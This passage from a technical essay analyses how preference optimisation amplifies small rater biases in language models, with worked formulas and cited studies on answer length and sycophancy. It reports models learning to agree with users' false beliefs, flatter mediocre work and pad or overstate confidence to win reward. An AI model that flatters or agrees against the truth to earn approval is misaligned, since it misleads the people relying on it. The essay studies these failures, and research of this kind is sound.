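| 60% of the time | 0.41 | 14% | 86% | 99.7% |

Both predictions at the end of the first section follow from this formula. If the starting model agrees half the time, raters with a 55% preference for agreement produce a model that agrees in 55% of its answers at τ = 1 and in 88% at τ = 0.1. The proportionate response that optimists might expect occurs only when the developer weights reward and KL divergence equally (τ = 1). Reducing the raters' preference to 52% helps a good deal, but at τ = 0.05 a model that starts out agreeing in 10% of its answers still ends up agreeing in 36%.

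The KL penalty doesn't prevent such a large shift for such a small reward, because the shift adds little KL divergence. Moving from 10% agreement to 86% without otherwise changing the answers has a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At τ = 0.05 the penalty is 0.05 × 1.6, or 0.08. The extra reward is 0.20 on a further 76% of answers, or 0.15 on average. Even a model that always agreed would have a divergence of only 2.3 nats, the natural logarithm of 10. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) makes the general point that very small but well-targeted changes to a model can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. Whether to agree is close to a yes-or-no choice, and shifting the odds of one such choice adds little divergence, however long the answer is.

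The argument from accuracy is correct that agreeing more often can add only a little reward, at most 0.18 in this example. The behaviour still changes a lot because the penalty for changing it is even smaller.

### When answers of the same kind differ in reward

The constant gap is a convenience. In general, some agreeing answers earn more than some corrections and others earn less. Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers this case. Let g be any feature of an answer that one can score, such as 1 for agreeing and 0 for not. The change in its average under optimisation is

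$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\tau}\right)$$

The covariance is positive when answers with the feature tend to have larger values of e^(r/τ) than answers without it. It depends only on the starting model's answers and their rewards, so a developer could in principle estimate the change before training. Because the weight is exponential, the highest-reward answers affect the covariance far out of proportion to their number, and more so as τ falls.

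For a yes-or-no feature the formula becomes easier to read. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree, m₁ the average of e^(r/τ) over those answers, and m₀ its average over the rest. Then

$$\text{change in the share that agree} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Equivalently, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, which equals e^(δ/τ) when the reward gap δ is constant. Under weak optimisation, the probability of agreement, p, changes by approximately p(1 − p) times the average reward gap, divided by τ. With p at 10%, a gap of 0.20 and τ = 1, this approximation gives an increase of 1.8 percentage points, while the exact increase is 2.0. Theorem 2 extends this result to many questions. If the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average, agreement rises, at least while the optimisation is weak enough.

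The factor p(1 − p) measures how evenly the starting model's answers are split between agreeing and not agreeing. It is largest, at 0.25, when the model agrees half the time, and close to zero when the model almost always does the same thing. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting model which is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks, will show almost no amplification. This is correct under weak optimisation, but it can fail when optimisation is stronger. A starting model that agrees with a false belief once in 1,000 answers would do so about 5% of the time, or fifty times as often, at a gap of 0.20 and τ = 0.05. At τ = 0.03 the figure would be close to half. A model that agreed once in a million answers would still almost never do so at either setting. The drift should therefore appear first on questions where the starting model's answers already vary.

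The direction of the drift can reverse as optimisation gets stronger, because high rewards then dominate. Shapira and colleagues give an algebraic example, illustrated here with numbers. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 0.2 more than an ordinary correction, but one correction in 100 is outstanding and earns 0.8 more than an ordinary one. (Raters would prefer it to an agreeing answer about 65% of the time.) On average, agreeing answers earn 0.19 more than corrections. If 10% of answers agree before training, that share rises to 12% at τ = 1 and 16% at τ = 0.2. At τ = 0.1 it falls to under 3%, because optimisation is now strong enough to heavily favour the outstanding corrections.

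The tactful and fawning answers show the opposite reversal. Their average gap was −0.02, but training makes the model less agreeable only when τ is above about 33, where optimisation barely changes the model at all. The odds of agreement rise by a factor of 1.35 at τ = 1 and by a factor of 52 at τ = 0.1, assuming all corrections earn the same reward. The fawning answers lower the average, but training can shift the model from fawning to tactful agreement. Lopsided losses can therefore determine the sign of the average gap without giving much protection against sycophancy, because raters who penalise clumsy flattery still reward skilful flattery.

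This limits what one can infer from the sign of the average reward gap, which Theorems 4 and 5 describe. Under strong optimisation, the outcome depends on whether the best answers the starting model can produce agree with the user or correct them. If developers can make the starting model capable of excellent corrections, more optimisation may reduce sycophancy.

### Best-of-N

Selecting the best of N sampled answers follows a similar rule. For each answer y, let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers whose reward is no higher than that of y. An answer wins if it outscores the other N − 1 candidates, which happens with probability U^(N−1). Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 3 gives the resulting change:

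$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

With N at 100, an answer that ranks above 99% of the starting model's output has a 37% chance of being picked, while one that ranks above 90% has a chance of about three in 100,000. The picked answer therefore almost always comes from the top few per cent. If agreeing answers are over-represented there, best-of-N will return more of them. Unlike the formula for optimal training, this result is exact whenever no two candidates tie, because best-of-N only samples answers and picks the best.

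The more an answer's other qualities affect its reward, the less best-of-N amplifies a given gap. Suppose agreement adds 0.2 to the reward and 10% of candidates agree. If other qualities only broke ties, an agreeing answer would win whenever there was at least one among the candidates, which happens 65% of the time with N = 10 and almost always with N = 100. If the other qualities together instead add a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1, the share of winners that agree rises only to about 13% with N = 10, 15% with N = 100 and 19% with N = 10,000, because best-of-N then selects mostly for those other qualities.

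### Where the idealisation breaks

The same competition affects training. If other features vary independently of agreement, the factor e^(δ/τ) still holds exactly at a given τ, but reaching that τ requires a much larger KL divergence, because the model has to shift on everything else too. Weighting a normal distribution of rewards with standard deviation σ by e^(r/τ) produces a KL divergence of σ²/(2τ²). A budget of K nats is therefore enough for a τ of σ/√(2K), and the odds of agreement grow by a factor of about

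$$e^{\,\delta\sqrt{2K}/\sigma}$$

In the simple example, 1.6 nats raised agreement from 10% to 86%. With σ = 1 and a gap of 0.20, the same 1.6 nats raise it only to about 14%, 10 nats to 21%, and 100 nats to 65%. A σ of 1 is plausible, because it would mean that raters pick the higher-reward of two random answers about 72% of the time, which is close to the accuracy that Sharma and colleagues reported for Anthropic's reward model.

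Experiments do use budgets of this size. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, best-of-N in Gao and colleagues' work had a KL divergence of about 10 nats at N = 60,000, and their reinforcement learning runs had roughly ten times as much. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning gains much less reward per nat than best-of-N, so a real run with 100 nats would probably fall well short of 65%. The large changes in the table above therefore best describe cases where answers differ mainly in agreement. With a realistic mixture of features, amplification has the same cause but needs more optimisation.

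Competing features can also be correlated with agreement. Friendliness and a confident tone often accompany it and would widen the effective gap, while truthfulness works against it when the user is wrong. If a correction scored 0.30 for being true and an agreeing answer scored 0.24 for agreeing, the net gap would be −0.06, and optimisation would make the model correct people more often. Some qualities also have a ceiling. Once every answer has perfect spelling, optimisation can't improve spelling further and acts more on whatever still varies.

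Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, and real reward models learn from finite data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much this matters for genuine improvement. For normally distributed rewards they prove that the true gain from optimisation grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget. A bigger budget stops helping once it exceeds about ln M. To test this, they had a reward model with 70 billion parameters stand in for the raters and label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, and used each to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to 128 new questions. For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain achieved. But ln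 M itself did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels contained noise, so the experiment supports very slow growth more firmly than it supports the square root. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the law on human choices, or on a language model trained by reinforcement learning.

By this law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40 per cent. Detecting a general preference for agreement takes far less data. The standard error of a log-odds near zero, estimated from n comparisons, is about 2/√n. If the gap is 0.20, 400 mixed comparisons already put the estimate two standard errors from zero, and 10,000 reduce the standard error to 0.02. This assumes that the reward model treats agreement as one feature across all topics. A few hundred comparisons is too optimistic in practice, because Gao and colleagues found that their reward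 models hardly beat chance with fewer than about 2,000. But the contrast suggests that a shortage of data will usually limit real improvement more than it keeps the reward model from learning a widespread bias.

The effect of τ also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving τ. The formula δ = ln(P/(1 − P)) applies only if the reward model's scores are true log-odds, and developers often rescale them. A developer can also stretch the scale without noticing. Suppose five raters judge each pair independently, each with a 55% preference for the agreeing answer, and the dataset keeps only the majority verdict. The agreeing answer then wins 59% of the time, and its reward gap rises from 0.20 to 0.38 because majority voting removes random disagreement. Values of τ from different projects are therefore hard to compare. Best-of-N avoids this problem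 because it uses only the order of the scores.

Training runs also stop before they reach the optimum. Gao and colleagues found that in their setup the KL penalty acted much like stopping early, and they set it to zero in most of their experiments, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to other settings. Without the penalty, τ has no meaningful value, so one has to judge the strength of optimisation by how far the model has moved. The formulas also treat each question separately, whereas a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. If training reinforces agreement where users are right, the habit could spread to questions where they are wrong, even if the reward model favours corrections there. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that approximate optimisation and limited models could alter the amplification they predict.

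### How this differs from reward over-optimisation

Researchers already had a name for a related failure. In reward over-optimisation, a model trained too hard against a reward model keeps scoring higher while its answers get worse. Gao and colleagues measured it in a setting without people. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, played the part of the human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a language model against them. The smaller models' scores kept rising. The gold model's scores for the same answers rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score under best-of-N followed

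$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and on its data. They chose this curve from results with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the small reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Its scores then differ from its raters' judgements, and optimisation selects the answers it scores too highly. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, the reward model predicts every rater choice correctly, and optimisation amplifies a preference that the raters really have.

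Gao and colleagues wrote that a mismatch between the raters' labels and what people actually want is a separate source of over-optimisation, and cited the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp its object. Their experiment could not capture this mismatch because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Their curves measure only the risk from a poor copy of the raters, so anyone who uses them to decide how much optimisation is safe leaves out the risk from the raters' own preferences.

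The usual remedies can reduce over-optimisation, but they don't remove a preference that the raters share. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and their curve for reinforcement learning implies that periodically retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons would help too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes a parallel case of a shared preference, in which annotators favour conventional text even between equally correct answers. That bias can remain even when the reward is estimated perfectly, and it persists as the dataset grows. Fresh comparisons might make sycophancy worse, since each new round of raters would reward agreement again, starting from a model that already agrees more.

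Over-optimisation should eventually show up as a falling win rate when a developer asks new raters to compare the trained model with an earlier version. But if the reward model accurately reflects its raters' preferences, people with the same tastes will keep preferring the more sycophantic model, so the developer has to check accuracy or sycophancy directly to notice the problem.

The term "over-optimisation" can obscure the difference between these two failures. Lambert defines it broadly, as improvement on a proxy that diverges from the true goal, which covers both. But the three sources of error he lists, following a talk by John Schulman, are a reward model that cannot fit the preferences, one that overfits its data, and a policy that trains too hard against it. A reward model that fits biased preferences perfectly has neither of the first two problems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model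 Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and similar methods, which use no separate reward model, also over-optimise. Their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, fit the curve Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning.

A real training run can suffer from both failures, and researchers can tell them apart by comparing the reward model's preferences with people's on pairs of answers that differ in one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this for several biases and concludes that standard training pipelines magnify subtle quirks in the data. If the reward model favours a feature more than people do, better data or a better reward model can remove the difference. If the preferences match, the developer has to optimise less or change the reward itself, for instance by adding the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose.

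## Longer answers: the size of the bias and the size of the drift

Length is the easiest bias to track through training because researchers can count the words both in the answers raters choose and in the answers the trained model writes. As an invented example, suppose that when two answers differ by 50 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), raters pick the longer one 55% of the time. That preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20, or about 0.004 per token. Suppose also that the starting model's answer lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and that only length affects reward.

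Optimisation reweights each answer by e^(r/τ). When reward rises in a straight line with length, this slides the whole distribution towards longer answers without changing its shape. If each token adds reward s and the standard deviation is σ, then

$$\text{increase in average length} = \frac{s\,\sigma^2}{\tau}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{(\text{increase})^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

At τ = 0.05, the average answer grows by 0.004 × 2,500 / 0.05 = 200 tokens, with a KL divergence of 8 nats. The extra length adds 0.8 to the reward, and the penalty subtracts 0.4. The new average is four standard deviations above the old one. The starting model would have reached that length in about three of every 100,000 answers.

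The example's weakest assumption is that every additional token adds the same reward. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. Scores rose in a nearly straight line among short answers, levelled off among longer ones and in some cases dipped slightly for the longest. A real model's answers should therefore stop getting longer sooner than the example suggests.

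### Growth on three datasets

Singhal and colleagues fitted a reward model to each of the three datasets in which they had counted how often the longer answer won. They then optimised a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against each reward model using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL coefficient of 0.04.

| Dataset | Longer answer wins | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
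|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27% |

WebGPT had the weakest preference for length of the three datasets, but training on it lengthened answers the most. Answers more than doubled in length on WebGPT, compared with growth of 59% on RLCD and 27% on Stack Exchange. The Stack Exchange model had little room to grow because its answers were already close to the length limit. Even so, the drift wasn't proportional to the preference in the data.

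To estimate how much of the reward gain came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands. The within-band figure is unreliable because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few bands contained answers from both before and after training. With a heavier KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, length accounted for 85% of the gain on WebGPT, 43% on Stack Exchange and 81% on RLCD.

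The WebGPT run looks a lot like the invented example. A gain of 0.82 over 130 extra tokens is about 0.006 per token. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, it averaged 141 tokens. If lengths are roughly normal, this implies a standard deviation of about 29 tokens, so training moved the average by about 4.5 standard deviations. (Real length distributions are usually skewed, so this is a loose comparison.)

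The reward model also overestimated how much better the new answers were. If its 0.82 gain in reward is read as log-odds, raters should choose the new answer 69% of the time, but a panel of simulated judges built on OpenAI's models chose it 58% of the time.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, which was highest at a target length and fell on either side. The simulated judges preferred the length-trained model to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. The rates for models trained on the learned reward were similar, at 58%, 58% and 63%.

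The judges preferred the longest of eight samples to an ordinary one only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those samples were longer than the length-trained models' answers. Since length alone doesn't explain the length-trained models' win rates, training on length must have changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model added description instead. Without the penalty, the length-trained models did worse on both datasets. Whatever the mechanism, training on a word count achieved the same win rates as training on the reward models, so those win rates are poor evidence that the reward models had learned much about quality.

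### Changing the strength of optimisation

In the invented example, growth is inversely proportional to the KL coefficient τ, so tripling τ should cut growth by two thirds. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the coefficient to 0.12, growth on WebGPT fell from 130 tokens to 20, more than the formula predicts. On RLCD, growth rose from 35 to 38. On Stack Exchange it fell from 54 to 47, but the length limit makes that result weak evidence. The KL coefficient therefore has a large effect in some runs, but it isn't a dependable way to control length.

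Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect in *Loose lips sink ships* when they removed the penalty altogether. They trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, once with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and once with no penalty. Without the penalty, the summaries were more than four times as long, and GPT-4 rated them worse, with a win rate of 42% against 58% for the penalised model. Summaries are meant to be short, so the original raters probably did not want this extra length.

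*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found similar growth with DPO. It used two sets of human choices, HH-RLHF and a collection of Reddit summaries. The preferred answers were on average only about 5% longer than the rejected ones in the first set and 8% longer in the second. A model with 2.8 billion parameters trained on these choices wrote answers about twice as long as either the preferred or the rejected ones, and many were far longer than typical answers in the training data. Average answer length increased as the KL coefficient fell from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.05.

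Much of the growth in length came early in training. In a run on HH-RLHF at a coefficient of 0.1, the model's answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate, judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Further training increased the length and the KL divergence but not the win rate.

These results fit the prediction that small preferences grow under optimisation, but they don't show that the model was faithfully amplifying what raters liked. Park and colleagues examined DPO's implicit reward. On the training data, it had little or no correlation with length. On answers the trained model wrote itself, length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward. Some of that difference may arise because the new answers covered a different range of lengths, but it also resembles the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. *Length Desensitization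 in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's own objective is sensitive to length.

### The reward model's part in it

Singhal and colleagues conclude that their reward models were the main source of the length bias, whereas in the idealised account the reward model reproduces the raters' slight preference for longer answers and the optimiser amplifies it. Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack Exchange and 0.67 on RLCD.

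A high correlation doesn't prove that a reward model exaggerates the raters' preference. If a model had learned only that longer answers win 55% of the time, its rewards would correlate perfectly with length and still describe that preference accurately. The reward models' confidence is stronger evidence. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between each reward model's scores for the two answers in every training pair. Most gaps stayed near zero, which means the model barely distinguished the answers. Where it was confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, and it also did so in the overwhelming majority of its confident mistakes. An accurately learned 56% preference would not justify that much confidence.

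Some amplification therefore happened before the language model's training began. Singhal and colleagues suspect that a small set of easy pairs, in which the better answer is also the longer one, has an outsized influence. Length is simple to detect, so a reward model that learns subtler features poorly may rely on it heavily.

If so, changing the data should help. One fix was to discard pairs until longer answers won as often as shorter ones at every size of length difference. The results varied widely:

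| Dataset | Accuracy, original → balanced | Correlation with length, original → balanced |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 |
| Stack Exchange | 70.0% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left a reward model that did little better than chance. On RLCD, most of the correlation remained. Balancing succeeded only on Stack Exchange. The reward model there lost 8 points of accuracy, but the language model trained against it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 before training. The simulated judges preferred those answers to the ones from standard training 57% of the time.

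Another fix added training pairs that ranked a rejected answer to the right question above a good answer to a different one, to teach the reward model to check relevance. This roughly halved the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT and cut it by about a third on the other two datasets, with no loss of accuracy. But on RLCD, the language model's answers were longer than under standard training (112 tokens against 94), even though the reward model depended less on length.

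### What the extra words are worth

Hu and colleagues argue that longer answers win because they contain more information. To support this, they divide an answer's quality into two parts. *Desirability* covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by its conditional entropy, and it rises with word count. If they are right, a model that learns to write longer answers has partly learned to give the user more information.

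One study used TÜLU 2, a family of open models available with and without DPO training, to test how much of DPO's benefit depends on length. DPO lengthened the answers by about 40%. GPT-4 then judged the answers against two sets of its own, one ordinary and one matched for length.

| Model size | Win-rate gain from DPO, ordinary opponent | Win-rate gain from DPO, opponent of similar length | Share of gain that survives |
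|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.7 points | 3.2 points | 68% |
| 13 billion | 6.5 points | 5.1 points | 79% |
| 70 billion | 8.3 points | 7.0 points | 84% |

Percentage points are an awkward unit here because all these models usually lose, and a small change near zero can be a large change in the odds. The 7-billion-parameter model won only 3.6% of its comparisons before DPO, and 5.8% against opponents of similar length. In log-odds, 53%, 56% and 67% of the gains remain after matching for length. The matching used bands 200 words wide, so a 390-word answer could face a 210-word opponent, and some of the remaining gain may still come from length.

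Even so, half or more of the gain seems real as judged by GPT-4, a much better result than on WebGPT. The two studies differ in too many ways to say why. Singhal and colleagues divided up a reward model's score, while Hu and colleagues divided up a judge's win rate, and the models and training data also differed. Longer answers can evidently come with anything from a clear improvement to almost none. Because much of TÜLU 2's gain seems real, gaming explains its longer answers only in part, at most.

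### Corrections and their costs

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount of reward for each token. Singhal and colleagues tried this penalty in PPO, and on two of the three datasets training failed to raise the reward at all. On the third, RLCD, training succeeded and the average answer fell from 94 tokens to 72, but the simulated judges preferred the model to the standard one only 44% of the time. Other adjustments to PPO sometimes reduced length with less effect on the judges' preferences. On WebGPT, rescaling the reward during training removed over three quarters of the growth in length, and the judges were almost evenly split between the two models. On RLCD, the same method lowered the win rate to 41%.

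Park and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO. At a given KL coefficient, it shortened answers substantially and made no statistically significant difference to the win rate. In their longest comparison on HH-RLHF, the penalised model finished with answers almost half as long, less than 40% of the KL divergence and a higher win rate than the unpenalised model. They suggest that once length stops being an easy way to improve, the model learns more complex preferences. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* also reports better performance with answers 10–40% shorter, using a method that separates the preference for verbosity from the rest of the training signal.

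A fixed length penalty treats a useful paragraph and a useless one alike, so several methods try to separate length from quality inside the reward model. ODIN, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, has one output for length and another for quality. Shen and colleagues train two reward models together, a large main one and a small one that receives text scrambled with random noise. The noise destroys much of the meaning but leaves the length intact. Only the models' combined score has to match the raters' choices, so the small model should learn what length can predict about those choices, leaving the large one to learn the rest. The developer then discards the small model.

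With this method, training lengthened one model's answers to HH-RLHF questions by 14%, compared with 34% under ordinary training. Human judges gave the resulting model a win rate of 57% against the ordinarily trained one, counting ties as half a win. Shen and colleagues used only a limited number of samples and acknowledge that their method reduces the bias without removing it. Ordinary training lengthened the answers of two other starting models by less than 10%, so there was less to correct.

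Zhao and colleagues instead train their reward model so that its scores correlate as little as possible with those their small network predicts from length. This makes the model less accurate when raters chose the longer answer and more accurate when they chose the shorter one. Overall accuracy falls slightly, because raters chose the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. They argue that this isn't a real loss, because ranking by length alone would score 100% on the pairs where raters chose the longer answer, without any understanding of the text. They are right that accuracy on such data makes a biased reward model look better than it is. But if longer answers are sometimes better, a reward model that ignores length will also miss some real differences.

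They report better length-controlled win rates, a common measure that estimates statistically how often a model would win if length had no effect. This measure may overcorrect. GPT-4's concise answers won 10.8% of the time in Hu and colleagues' human study, but their length-controlled win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, was 35.2%. The human votes aren't an ideal standard either, since people may also be biased towards length. It is therefore hard to tell from a win rate alone exactly what was lost in a correction.

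### Newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have curated their training data to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) checked whether this worked by testing five reward models, four recent ones at or near the top of a public leaderboard and an older one based on DeBERTa. For each school maths question, the researchers prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

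All five models showed a statistically significant bias, but not in the same direction. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, but it often picked the correct answer when it was padded, presumably because it was long. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct answer less often when it was padded, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection in the training data.

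Newer reward models don't always penalise length. On a broad set of questions, rewards from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the overcorrected models, still had a positive correlation with length of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Longer answers may well be better on average in that set. A reward model can also penalise padding in arithmetic while giving fuller answers higher rewards elsewhere, and a single number for "length bias" hides that difference between tasks.

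Fein and colleagues also propose a correction. They find the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates padded answers from concise ones, then subtract the component of each activation along it. This lowered the DeBERTa correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 and slightly raised Skywork-Llama-8B's, so it worked against both kinds of bias. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to held-out maths questions, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on the leaderboard's own test fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as no meaningful loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to 5 points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

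They didn't examine how much of each bias passes into the language models trained against these reward models. Bias is harder to judge in the finished models. In Hu and colleagues' data, GPT-4's ordinary answers averaged 363 words, but we can't tell how much of that length came from raters without data from the same model before preference training. If developers optimise against reward models that penalise padding, their assistants could end up too terse.

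### Corrections that move the problem

A length penalty can also push a model towards another feature that the reward model overvalues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several candidates, including paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues demonstrate such a shift in training. They optimised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, with penalties of 0, 4 or 8 reward points per 100 tokens and four runs at each setting.

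The penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. But when the model answered trivia questions in its own words, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. None of this happened in the runs without a penalty. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to the length penalty discouraging hedging, which takes extra words, and to reward models already giving higher scores to a confident tone.

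That is a lot of harm for a 34-token reduction in length. The harm may usually be smaller, because Skywork-Llama-8B is one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues found to be already overcorrected, so penalising length further could have made an existing bias worse. The experiment shows that the penalty led to both overconfidence and lower accuracy, but not that the overconfidence caused the drop in accuracy.

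Standard tests can miss such failures. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that adjusts rewards using a fitted curve of reward against length. On a set of general questions, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But that figure pools answers to different questions, while optimisation selects among answers to the same question. When they measured it within each question, the correlation was negative for all four newer reward models after the correction, and in three of them this new bias was larger than the original. On maths questions, the correction lowered one reward model's best-of-N accuracy by 3.6 points.

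They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or lowers quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because the result of optimisation depends on what the starting model tends to write, and the test set may not contain such answers. To tell the difference, a developer has to optimise a model against the corrected reward and measure several features of what it writes. Of 30 published works on reducing bias that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without moving it. The corrections may still have worked, and 12 of the works did report real improvement in the optimised model's answers.

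A penalty on length could make a model more sycophantic, because telling people they are wrong seems to take more explaining than agreeing with them. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which people described a quarrel and other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the training run, the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on their measure of sycophancy.

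## Agreement and flattery under increasing optimisation

Sycophancy is harder to track through training than length, because there is no simple way to count it. Researchers usually ask a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a hint of what the user thinks, and measure how much the answer changes. They can repeat this test as optimisation gets stronger and plot the change against the amount of optimisation. If the mathematics of amplification is right, sycophancy should rise where the reward model favours agreement and fall where it favours correction.

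### Three forms of sycophancy under the Claude 2 reward model

Sharma and colleagues produced such curves for the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which had learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. They tracked three forms of sycophancy. To measure *feedback sycophancy*, they had a model comment on arguments that the user claimed to like or dislike. GPT-4 then judged whether the comments were more positive than those the model gave without the hint, and the score is how much more often they were for liked arguments than for disliked ones. *Answer sycophancy* is the change in a model's accuracy when the user tentatively suggests or rejects an answer. *Mimicry sycophancy* is how often a model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, without naming the real poet.

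For best-of-N, they sampled 32 answers to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and used the reward model to pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. They also measured all three forms during the reinforcement learning (RL) that produced Claude 2. They repeated the RL measurements on an older model with its own reward model, trained partly on the same human choices.

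| Form | Best-of-N, Claude 2 reward model | RL training of Claude 2 | RL training of the older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Answer | Fell | No reported rise | Rose |
| Mimicry | Fell | Rose | No clear trend |

Only feedback sycophancy rose every time. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) chose it for their experiments in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* because it rose under best-of-N. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the results are mixed because agreement is only one of several features the reward model favours. That would fit the difference between the forms of sycophancy. When a user suggests a wrong answer to a trivia question, a response can't both agree and be truthful, and the reward model favours both. Praise for a mediocre argument contradicts no particular fact, so the preference for truth counts less against flattery. But this can't be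 the whole explanation, since answer sycophancy rose in the older model.

Best-of-32 also applies only a little optimisation, with a KL divergence of ln 32 − 31/32, or about 2.5 nats. In the earlier example, where agreement adds 0.2 to the reward and other qualities vary with a standard deviation of 1, it would raise agreement from 10% to only about 14%. Curves like these could easily hide a small preference. The falls in sycophancy are more informative, because they mean the highest-reward answers were less sycophantic than the starting model's average.

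Sharma and colleagues compared these results with those from a "non-sycophantic" reward model. This was the same network, but before each conversation they inserted a request for honest answers that ignore the user's opinions and mistakes, followed by an assistant's promise to comply. Best-of-N with the ordinary version consistently gave more sycophantic answers. So even where optimisation reduced sycophancy, the same network could have helped reduce it further. The comparison doesn't show that raters caused the difference, since a request to ignore the user's opinions might reduce sycophancy under any reward model.

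A harder test began with a model instructed to be sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 of its answers to each of their 266 misconceptions and used the Claude 2 reward model to select one for each. Sycophancy fell overall, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the selected answers still failed to correct the user. A perfect judge, which always prefers a truthful answer, would have failed on about 25% of these, because none of the 4,096 answers contained a correction. The reward model therefore selected a correction in only about a third of the hard cases where one was available. Where corrections were rare, they may have had to outscore the best of thousands of sycophantic answers.

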